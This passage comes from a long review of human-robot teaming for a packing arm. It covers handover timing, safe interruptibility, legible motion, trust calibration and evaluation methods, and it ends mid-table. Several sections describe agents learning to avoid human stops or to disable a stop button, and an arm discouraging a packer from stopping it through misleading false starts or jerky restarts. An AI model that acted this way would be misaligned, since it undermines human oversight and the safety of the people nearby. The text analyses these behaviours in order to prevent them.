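The machine can also request a handover at an extra cost a, and in the model a requested handover always succeeds. Requesting one is therefore better than not switching once B exceeds h + a, which is 0.5 with the paper's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. But the published rule leaves the machine in control until B reaches h/p, which is 1.0 for an inattentive person with p = 0.3, even though the machine should request a handover when B is between 0.5 and 1.0. The paper's derivation never compares a requested handover directly with no switch.

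In a simulation of a drone descending to a target height, the rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the human controller alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. A cruder rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far off target, had a cost of 55.3, higher than using either controller alone.

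The "human" was a second control formula, and the researchers chose the values of p by hand. The descent lasted only three seconds, control switched an average of 1.8 times, and each new controller worked at full skill from its first tenth of a second.

### The seconds before a person is ready

A real person who takes over may first have to look up, work out what the machine is doing and decide what to do about it. Suppose she was reading a packing list when the stack began to lean, and she needs τ seconds to regain awareness. If she gets control immediately, she handles the stack badly at first, with an expected harm of 2 per second. The total, including the switching cost, is

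2τ + 0.2(10 − τ) + 3 = 5 + 1.8τ.

If the arm alerts her but keeps control until she is ready, the total is

τ + 0.2(10 − τ) + 3 = 5 + 0.8τ.

These figures, including the seconds, are invented too.

| Seconds to regain awareness | Arm keeps control | She takes over at once | She takes over when ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 19.4 | 11.4 |

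If the person taking over needs more than 2.8 seconds to become alert, an immediate takeover is worse than leaving the arm in control. Waiting to hand over until she is ready raises that limit to 6.25 seconds. Beyond that, the arm should keep control, even though she would handle the stack five times as well once alert.

An earlier alert would give the person time to get ready before the danger starts, but earlier alerts are more often false. If each alert carries a penalty of 3 and a real one prevents a loss of 8, alerts are worthwhile only if more than three in eight are real.

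The same delay would undermine the delegation manager. With an intervention distance of 3, a failure cell may be only three moves away when the manager intervenes. A person who needs five moves to understand the situation would then be ready too late, however skilled she is. The manager would have to intervene earlier, or first choose a machine that can hold a safe position while she gets ready.

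### What an agent learns when people stop it

Takeovers also affect what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considered the outdoor work more important. A more capable agent might learn to disable the stop button.

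An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on its learning rule. Suppose a packing arm often reaches a position from which it could finish an order worth 10, but a person stops it there 80% of the time, and a stop is worth 0.

- Q-learning values the position by the best action available there. That gives 10, however often people stop the arm.
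- Sarsa values it by the action the arm actually takes next, including forced stops. That gives (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 0) = 2, so the arm learns to avoid the position.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action its own policy would have picked instead of the action the interruption forced.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The assumption about trying every action does not hold in a workplace where the agent's actions could seriously injure someone. The paper also leaves open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, such as MAPPO and HAPPO.

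Endless exploration has an awkward consequence for the stop button. If a person always stops the arm in some state, the arm never tries its other actions there. The proofs therefore let the agent ignore some commands. It obeys with a probability θ that rises towards 1, and one permitted schedule is

θ = 1 − 1/log t,

where t is the number of steps so far. After 1,000 steps, the agent still ignores about one command in seven, and after a million steps about one in 14. Holding the button down helps, because the agent draws again at every step. Replacing the 1 above log t with a smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

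The argument also requires the reward to be correct. If the reward leaves out injuries and the person stops the arm whenever it nears her hand, a safely interruptible arm keeps moving toward her hand as if she would never stop it. The designer should record the near miss as a safety cost, so that the arm learns about the danger without learning to avoid the stop.

### Stopping one member of a team

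In a team, agents can also learn from one another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars earn a reward for speed and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, which keeps both cars moving fast. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, his controls still work, but Bob's car is too close for him to use them safely.

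Several agents learning at once may never settle on an optimal policy, so the researchers define safe interruption differently. The agents must keep exploring every state and action, and interruptions must not change what an agent learns, on average, from a given state and action. Q-learning agents meet this definition if they see all their teammates' actions, but not if they see only their own.

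The proof uses a game in which two agents get a reward of 1 when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and chooses 0 only when exploring, 10% of the time. When the first agent chooses 0, it then gets the reward 10% of the time. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in nine steps out of ten, that rate falls to 1%, and the first agent cannot tell why.

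The remedy is to tell every agent when anyone has interrupted a teammate, and to discard those steps from training. The proof requires that the decision to interrupt not depend on how the step turns out, a condition that a person supervising a robot arm can easily break. Suppose each recorded step covers a whole reach, one reach in five slips, and the person stops the arm whenever she sees a slip begin. Discarding the interrupted steps then leaves only good reaches in the training data, so the arm learns that it never slips.

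El Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that the agents see the full state and store their estimates in a table. They leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the team into. Even under their definition, interruptions can steer a team towards one of several conventions. If a person keeps stopping the arm at the left bin, she may unintentionally teach it always to use the right one. The theory also doesn't cover what people learn. Discarding interrupted steps removes the incentive for Bob's car to tailgate, but it doesn't make Adam willing to brake again.

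### People who block actions during training

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human blocking in practice. For four hours, a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked actions that would cause a catastrophe, which the researchers defined for each game. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An agent without this blocking kept causing catastrophes because it forgot how to avoid them.

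The researchers concluded that their method would take too much human labour to scale to more challenging environments. One reason is that dangerous actions can be rare. At ten actions per second, a person sees 144,000 actions in four hours. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the imitator gets about 14 examples to learn from. If one in a million is dangerous, the person must watch for about 28 hours to see one. A learning agent may also find situations that the imitator misclassifies.

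Later methods make better use of each hour of human supervision. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes approaches in which a supervisor overrides unsafe actions and the agent then trains on the corrections. Arabneydi and colleagues store human and machine experience separately, so the designer can choose how much of each to use. In simulated drone defence, human input led to faster training and better performance, but both too much and too little advice were harmful. They also warn that human advice is expensive and can vary with mood and motivation.

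*UniIntervene++* (2026) cites RLIF, a method that treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward. This is the reverse of safe interruptibility. The penalty can teach an agent about a danger that its reward leaves out, but the agent could also avoid the penalty by making people reluctant to intervene, as Bob's car did.

In most of these methods, a person still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learning agent, which also decides when to return control. The person remains as a backup. This should reduce her workload, but she would be needed mainly when both agents had failed. After hours with nothing to do, she might well take longer than 2.8 seconds to understand what had gone wrong.

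## Making the agent understandable to its human partner

The person at the bench acts on her mental model, her working idea of what the arm will do and where it fails, both when she takes over from the arm and when she reaches past it. The National Academies committee reports a NATO working group's view that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Even when the first four conditions are met, an arm can injure someone who expects it to move differently.

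### From a wrong expectation to a collision

Suppose the arm's policy gives a contested bin to whichever is closer, the hand or the gripper. This is a sound rule, and two partners who both know it can avoid each other. But the hand is closer in 49 encounters out of 50, so the arm almost always gives way. The chance that a new packer sees no exception in her first 30 encounters is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. An accident can then happen as follows:

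1. She concludes that the arm always gives way to her.
2. She stops checking the gripper before she reaches, because checking takes time and has never made a difference.
3. One day she turns aside to fetch a carton. The gripper is now closer to the left bin than her hand is, so the arm goes ahead.
4. She turns back and reaches for the same bin at 1.5 m/s. The gripper is 40 cm from her hand and coming towards it at 0.5 m/s.
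5. The safety filter takes 0.1 seconds to register her reach and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The hand and the gripper meet after 0.21 seconds, with the gripper still moving at about 0.2 m/s.

She has almost no chance to correct her mistake, because she wasn't looking and 0.21 seconds is barely longer than the reaction delays of Simmons and colleagues' simulated partners.

Someone who inspected only the arm's policy would find nothing wrong with it. The easiest fix may be a slightly less efficient policy. If the arm gave way every time, it would lose its turn in one encounter out of 50, and its human partner's mental model of it would be correct.

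### Predictable and legible motion

A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early from the movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the distinction in 2013, as *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) recounts.

Both definitions use a cost C(ξ) for a path ξ, such as its length. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), the most predictable path to a known goal g is simply the cheapest one:

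ξ* = argmin C(ξ), over all paths from the start to g.

For legibility, the observer has seen the robot move from its start S to a point Q and has to infer where it is going. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) gives a formula that compares the cost of reaching g by way of Q with the cost of going there directly. If all goals are equally likely at the start, then

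P(g | ξ_{S→Q}) ∝ exp(−C(ξ_{S→Q}) − C(ξ*_{Q→g})) / exp(−C(ξ*_{S→g})).

A goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal g*,

∫ P(g* | ξ_{0→t}) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where the weight f(t) is larger early in the movement. Designers often subtract a penalty for length, since otherwise the robot might exaggerate its path without limit.

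The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose the bins are 40 cm in front of the gripper, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and each centimetre of path adds 0.5 to the cost. The straight path to the left bin is 41.2 cm long. After 14 cm of it, the formula gives the left bin a probability of 77%. If the arm first moves diagonally, 10 cm left and 10 cm forward, the probability after the same distance is 95%. This path is 44.1 cm long, 7% longer than the straight one.

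The arm should move legibly when the person doesn't know its goal and predictably when she does. The diagonal path helps her if she doesn't know which bin the arm will choose. But if a lamp over the left bin has already signaled the choice, she expects the gripper to take the straight path. The diagonal path would bring it 7 cm to the side of that, where she may be resting her other hand.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that legible motion can improve people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. But feeling safer doesn't necessarily mean having fewer collisions, and the formula assumes that someone is watching. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), the effects of legible motion in a hallway depended on whether people were distracted and how the robot's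 intent was represented. A packer who is reading a list will miss the diagonal movement, so the arm also needs a signal that she can notice without watching it.

When a person is steering, the robot has no goal of its own and must infer hers. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's motion should show which goal it has inferred, and that the amount of control it takes should show how confident it is. She can then correct a wrong guess before the robot has done much based on it.

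### Getting to know the agent before the work starts

An agent's motion reveals only its next action, so people need some kind of introduction to learn its general habits. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of introduction with none. Sixty participants, in three groups of 20, each flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based agent flew another. Each pair had to identify targets on a map, and the weapons of hostile targets, without losing too much health.

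One group read a six-page document about the agent, inspired by the "model cards" that describe machine learning models. A second played a training round with the agent. The third learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

In interviews afterwards, people mainly valued two kinds of information:

- How the agent made decisions, especially how it chose its path and targets. This helped 23 participants anticipate its behaviour and redirect it.
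- Its strengths and weaknesses compared with their own, which 13 participants mentioned. Weapons did less damage to the agent's aircraft, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

The agent set its priorities with two formulas, which most people found too complex to be useful during play.

Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the unprepared group did, especially in the first two rounds. The unprepared group began to do the same later. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those with a training round and 1,275 for the unprepared group. Preparation therefore mainly helped people find a sensible division of labour sooner, which could matter more for safety than the final score.

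Each kind of introduction had drawbacks. Many people who read an introduction left all the dangerous work to the agent, which kept them from earning the highest scores. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had played a training round were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration.

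The results of a short quiz after the last round are more worrying. Out of three questions about what the agent would do, the readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, the training-round group 1.84 and the unprepared group 1.50, and the differences were not significant. One question was whether the agent would fly to a single nearby target or to a distant cluster. Only 60% of the readers and 47% of the training-round group got it right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

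Another question was about a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. The agent prioritizes a quarter only if it has at least seven more. Fewer than half of each group answered correctly. The packer who expects the arm to always give way makes the same kind of mistake, because she has learned the rule but not when it stops applying.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. At the bench, the document should list the exceptions in plain words ("the arm goes first if the gripper is closer"), and the practice session should demonstrate one of them at low speed. This approach works only if someone can state the agent's rules, which is hard when a neural network has learned them.

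### Policies that people can read or edit

One solution is to give the agent a decision tree as its policy, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Minecraft. A robot with a hand-designed tree collected and crafted materials while a person built a house. The screen showed either no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot had decided, or the full tree with the active branch highlighted.

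In the first experiment, 48 people only watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot. The researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast they had built it alone.

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train tree policies for Overcooked. Fifty people played four games in each of two kitchens, with ten per condition. Some could edit the tree between games, some could only look at it, and some never saw it.

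| What people saw | Situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Watching Minecraft | Better understanding of the robot's decisions |
| Full tree | Watching Minecraft | Better understanding, and better predictions of its next actions |
| Short phrase | Novices building | Faster than with no explanation |
| Full tree | Novices building | No gain, and slower than with the short phrase |
| Either explanation | Experts building | Slower than with no explanation |
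| Tree shown between games | Overcooked | No measurable gain in score |
| Tree edited between games | Overcooked, kitchen with optional collaboration | Higher scores than with an unchanging tree |

The full tree helped people predict the robot's actions when they were only watching, but it didn't make anyone build faster, probably because a person reading a tree isn't looking at her work. Near a moving gripper, that distraction could cause an accident, so designers should show detailed explanations before or between shifts and limit the display during work to a few words.

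People's opinions of the Minecraft robot didn't match their results. They rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. In the condition that left out the robot's guess about their actions, they also trusted it more with the tree than without.

The tree policies also scored lower with their simulated training partners, earning 315 in one kitchen and 171 in the other, compared with 403 and 295 for a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play. When paired with people, the network beat every tree condition in the kitchen that required collaboration. In the other kitchen, it had no significant advantage over the trees that people could edit. People who already knew decision trees well improved more in that kitchen, so editing may suit engineers better than packers.

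Editing the program makes the arm easier to direct, but it also lets a packer delete a waiting step that slows her down. The safety filter therefore has to stay outside the part of the program she can change.

Language models can also write such trees. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model write one tree that predicts the partner's behaviour and another that chooses the agent's action. After each trial run in Overcooked, the model reads a record of the game, identifies a branch that did harm and rewrites it. The program keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one. The finished tree runs without the language model, which cuts the delay per decision by 97% compared with two agents that consult a language model during play.

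The researchers, at Sun Yat-sen University, claim that their method earned 35.4% more reward with simulated partners than the average of eight other methods. The gain over the best of the eight is about 6%. Their trial with people compared the rewards of three versions of their own method, so it does not show whether anyone who read the tree could predict what the agent would do.

These Overcooked trees also describe only part of the agent's behaviour. They choose jobs, such as fetching an onion, and separate software plans the movements. A packer who had memorised such a tree would know that the arm was about to fetch a part, but not which side of her hand it would pass.

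### When a better agent makes a worse team

What people learn about an agent can become wrong when a developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients, and she has no reason to start checking its predictions for them.

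In one experiment, online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A worker gained 4 cents by accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents by accepting wrong advice. She could also pay to have the correct answer computed, for no net gain or loss. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

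Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Consider a worker who has learned its old errors perfectly and hasn't noticed the change. Before the update she earned 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. If the updated AI fails only on objects where it failed before, she still earns 3.2 cents. If all of its errors are on objects where she trusts it, she earns

(0.65 × 4) − (0.15 × 16) = 0.2 cents.

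The experiment showed the same pattern. An update that introduced new errors left teams worse off than no update, while one that only removed errors improved their results.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the calculation above, this is 0.65/0.80, or 81%, which is still low enough to eliminate most of the worker's earnings. Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. The researchers trained a simple model on 200 cases to predict hospital deaths, then retrained it on 5,000. A standard measure of its accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%.

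Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L_c = L + λ_c · D,

where D equals L for cases that the old version got right and zero for all others. With λ_c = 1, mistakes on those cases count double. In tests on hospital deaths, repeat offending and credit risk, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. Penalties for departing from the old version's predictions worked less well, partly because the simplest of them also preserved its mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user in search of a better trade-off.

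These systems give advice and never move. A similar penalty for the arm might be

λ · E[safe(s) · KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s))],

where safe(s) is 1 in states that the old policy handled safely and 0 elsewhere, and KL measures how far the new policy's actions differ from the old ones. The price would be speed, because the penalty would also discourage faster movements in states where the old ones were safe. If the developer wants those movements anyway, the packer needs a new practice session.

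### Matching trust to reliability

Trust is easier to work with as a number: the person's estimate of the chance that the agent will act correctly in a given situation. If she gains b by relying on it when it is right and loses c when it is wrong, she should rely on it only when the true chance is above

c/(b + c).

With the rewards in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the threshold is 16/20, or 80%. If a failure could break a finger, c is so much larger than b that the threshold is close to 100%. Overreliance is relying on the agent when the true chance is below the threshold, and underuse is not relying on it when the true chance is above the threshold.

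Her trust can be right on average and still be dangerous. Suppose the arm stops in time for 99.9% of the reaches it can see and 60% of those that a carton hides, and 2% of reaches are hidden. Its overall reliability is

(0.98 × 0.999) + (0.02 × 0.60) = 99.1%.

A packer who expects the arm to stop 99% of the time is almost exactly right about its average, but when a carton is in the way, the arm stops only 60% of the time. A display that warned her when the arm can't detect her hand would be more useful than one that showed the arm's overall reliability.

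Some evidence suggests that people underuse machines or work badly with them for reasons other than the machine's skill. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI member of some teams. These teams still did significantly worse than all-human teams (p = 0.0001), except on easy tasks. All-human teams also gained more from experience. These results are consistent with underuse, but the study measured team performance, not how much people relied on the "AI".

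Bowers and colleagues observed underuse more directly. Six people hesitated to use the agent's automatic mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to risk experimenting. Seven others gave the agent so many instructions that they neglected their own aircraft, and some became overwhelmed or failed the round.

Short experiments are less likely to reveal overreliance, because it does harm only when a usually reliable machine fails, and that may not happen in a single session. Bansal and colleagues addressed this by introducing new errors partway through, and their workers lost money by trusting the AI in cases where it used to be right. In the Minecraft study, the full tree raised trust in a robot that behaved the same with or without it, which is another reason for caution.

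### When the agent steers the person

People change their behaviour to suit a machine, so an agent trained to maximise the team's return can gain by changing them. Write π_H(π) for the policy a person adopts after working with an agent that follows π. The team's return is then

J(π, π_H(π)),

and the agent can raise it either by responding better to her or by getting her to act differently.

An agent can influence how people act without being trained to. Paleja and colleagues (2024) describe games in Coordination Ring with the clone-trained agent from the 2019 Overcooked study. When the human player put ingredients on the counter for the agent to pick up, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the player stopped handing over ingredients and carried them clockwise as the agent did, the team scored 40. The agent's weakness pushed the player into a strategy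 that was neither the best available nor the one people preferred. Paleja and colleagues also note that other researchers have used Overcooked to study deliberate influence on behaviour.

An agent trained with partners whose policies are fixed, as in Fictitious Co-Play, gains nothing by trying to change how those partners play in later games. A robot arm that keeps learning while it works with people who are also learning has a stronger incentive to influence their future behavior.

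Some influence is just good coordination. If the arm lights a lamp over the left bin, the packer will probably reach right, but the lamp gives her true information, and she can still choose the left bin. The arm could also influence her choice by starting towards the right bin to scare her off it and then changing direction. That would be manipulation, because it works by making her believe something false. The arm could use the legibility formula to do this, by picking the path that makes the wrong goal look most likely.

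Influence can also be manipulative without creating a false belief, if it penalizes her for exercising her authority. Suppose she stops the arm ten times a shift and each stop reduces output by one order. If the arm learns to discourage her with jerky restarts and she then stops it only twice, output rises by eight orders, which would count as an improvement in the team's return. A useful test is whether the influence would still work, and whether she would still accept it, if she knew what the arm was doing and why. The lamp passes this test, but the false start and the jerky restarts fail it.

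The NATO group's conditions for meaningful control would rule out much of this, because they require freedom of choice and the ability to change what the system does. But they are conditions for control, not terms that a training algorithm can use. Safe interruptibility can be built into training, but it covers only what agents learn from being stopped. A designer could extend the same approach with further limits, though each would need testing with people:

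- A limit on misleading motion. The probability that the legibility formula gives to the true goal must not fall below what the direct path would give.
- A check on interventions. If people stop the arm less often but near misses do not become rarer, the designer investigates before training continues.
- No reward for changing the person. Each update calculates the return with her recorded policy held fixed, so the arm gets no credit for changing her later behaviour. This also removes any reward for teaching her something useful, and it doesn't prevent false starts, because her recorded policy already includes her reaction to them.

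## Testing the team and putting it into service in stages

Even with a trained policy, a safety filter and a handover plan, a designer can't be sure how the arm and a packer will behave together. She can find out in five steps of rising cost and risk: cross-play, games with human proxies, scripted hard cases, trials with people, and supervised use at work. The first three can run in simulation, where a dangerous arm can fail without hurting anyone.

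### Cross-play

Cross-play can expose a convention that works only among agents from one training run, but the result depends on the choice of partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of partner in two-player Hanabi. The table shows average scores out of 25 for three of the study's agents. Off-belief learning trains an agent to rely on information from the game instead of on conventions, and its higher levels add some reasoning about the partner.

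| Agent | With its own copy | With the same method, trained separately | With other kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

The two learned agents lost less than a point with partners trained by the same method, but lost 31% and 44% of their score with other kinds of agent. A designer who tested them only with partners trained by the same method would wrongly conclude that they work well with unfamiliar partners.

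Hand-written partners that follow human-like rules add some variety to testing, but only if the agent has not trained with them. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with such partners and found that most of the agents played well only with the partners they had trained with.

The game also has to test coordination, not just how many states the agent has seen in training. OvercookedV2, the 2025 version by Gessler and colleagues, adds random events and gives the players different information. Some of its kitchens require the players to agree on a signal during the game. At the packing bench, the equivalent would be a packer who knows which order is urgent and has to find a gesture the arm will respond to correctly. Gessler and colleagues conclude that such tasks need new algorithms that can adapt during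 play.

A high cross-play score shows that an agent works with many other programs. It doesn't show that people share any of those programs' habits.

### Human proxies

Testing an agent with proxies built from recordings of human play is closer to testing it with people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a standard set of these proxies for Hanabi, based on a large collection of human games. Researchers can enter an agent to play with the proxies, and a leaderboard lists its mean and median scores. A separate contest ranks agents by how well they predict human actions, using cross-entropy, the same kind of measure that Carroll and colleagues applied to recordings of people.

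A team's mean and median scores can both be high even if it occasionally fails badly. Suppose a team scores 20 points in 97 games out of 100, and loses all its lives and scores 0 in the other three. Its median is 20 and its mean is 19.4. To judge safety, a reader needs the number of failed games and a description of each.

The proxies also have the same gaps as the recordings they are fitted to. Bard and colleagues noticed that people in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. A proxy fitted to such games would have few examples of how people carry on after a mistake, which is when a teammate's behaviour matters most for safety. The challenge's creators acknowledge that final validation of their proxies requires people to play directly with AI agents.

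### Scripted hard cases

Games with proxies sample the common situations again and again, and the rare ones hardly at all. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers write short "unit tests" that check a program on particular difficult inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. List situations that a good teammate should be able to handle, such as a partner who has stopped moving.
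2. Turn each into a starting position where the right action is obvious to a person, and set a time limit for the agent to take it.
3. Make several versions with small changes, such as a plate on a different counter, because a learned agent may pass one version and fail the next.
4. Watch the trained agents and play with them, doing odd things on purpose, and add a test for each new kind of failure.

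The tests fall into three groups. In the first, the agent faces an unusual state in which the right action is the same for almost any partner. In the second, the right action depends on what the partner is doing now. In the third, it depends on what the partner has been doing for a while, so the agent should need memory to pass. The last column of the table gives bench versions of some of the tests.

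| Test in Overcooked | Correct response | Version for the packing bench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down | The arm holds a part that the order doesn't need |
| There are unusually many objects on the counters | Keep playing normally | Loose parts and empty cartons cover the bench |
| The agent is in its partner's way | Move aside | The gripper rests where the packer needs to reach |
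| Both hold the same object, but the partner is closer to using it | Put it down | Both hold a left-bin part, and the packer is nearer the carton |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs | The packer has stopped to read a list |

The correct responses need some changes for a real workplace. Taking over from a motionless partner is right in a kitchen where nobody can get hurt, but a packer who is reading a list may reach out again at any moment. To pass the packing version of the test, the arm should have to do her job while keeping the required distance from her hands.

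Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times in four new kitchens. They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests. In one comparison, they started training episodes from states that had occurred in human games. This raised the test scores but left the average reward unchanged or lowered it, so a designer who looked only at reward would have rejected a change that made the agent more robust. Training with a mixture of two kinds of human model instead of clones alone raised the reward but barely changed the test results. They suspect that the reward rose mainly because their simulated test partners were a mixture of the same two kinds.

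To check that the tests were reasonable, they also ran them on a hand-designed planner. It passed 86% of the tests of unusual states and 95% of those that depend on the partner's present behaviour. It also passed 75% of the memory tests, although it has almost no memory. An agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has, so passing them is weak evidence of that ability.

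A computer could search for hard cases by training a partner to make the agent fail. Knott and colleagues object that in Overcooked such a partner would stand at the delivery counter, where it could keep the reward at zero. The objection is weaker for a search for injuries, because blocking a counter doesn't make the arm hit anyone. The simulated person could still lunge at the gripper, so the search should limit her to human speeds and count only collisions that the arm could have prevented.

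Scripted tests cover only the failures someone has thought of, and Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. An average score can also hide a dangerous pattern. If the arm always passes 39 versions of a test but always hits the simulated hand in the fortieth, its average is still 97.5%. The designer should report the score for the worst version separately.

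### Why score and acceptance come apart

Trials with people can reveal misunderstandings that no simulated partner would have, and also show whether people want the agent as a teammate. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, without telling them which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, because its designers had built it to work with unfamiliar partners.

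Team scores with SmartBot and with the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well.

One reason for the gap is that a score covers a whole game, while a person may judge the agent by a few moves that look senseless. The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues gave players a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% were for cards it already had enough information to identify as unplayable. Of the presses after a discard, 13% were for cards it had enough information to identify as playable. These moves were rare when the agents played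 with one another. Some may have been coded messages, like those sent by the agents that Foerster and colleagues trained.

A team can also score well because the person does extra work. In the 2019 Overcooked trial, for example, people learned to step around the agent, and the score did not measure their effort or annoyance.

#### Predicting what people will like

The 2025 study had 241 participants. Each played four games with each of two agents, out of a set of eight agents, and then rated the teamwork. The researchers tested whether they could have predicted these ratings from measurements made without people. The table shows the correlations between those measurements and the ratings, excluding an agent that played at random.

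| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How strongly one player's move is linked to the other's next move | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| How often it discarded cards that it knew it could play | −0.20 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.05 (not significant) |

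The score with the person predicted that person's ratings less well than several measurements that involved no people. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings (0.33²).

The ranking of the measurements is also uncertain. Every measurement except the score with the person describes an agent, so it has only seven values, one per agent, however many people rated them. An eighth or ninth agent could change the order considerably. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points, or 26% of the scale. But the seven agents did this between 0% and 0.5% of the time, so the estimate extends to twice the observed range.

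The study did settle one question left open in 2021 by showing that people do not reject learned agents as such. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues describe this as support for their earlier result, but it is much weaker evidence than the clear preference they found in 2021.

#### Rating scales

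Researchers have often written their own questions for each trial, which makes the answers hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard questionnaires developed using data from 409 people. One has 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The other has nine statements about the sense of being a team. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

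In one of their three studies, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Partner | Partner's cooperativity | Sense of being a team | Own contribution (part of the team scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
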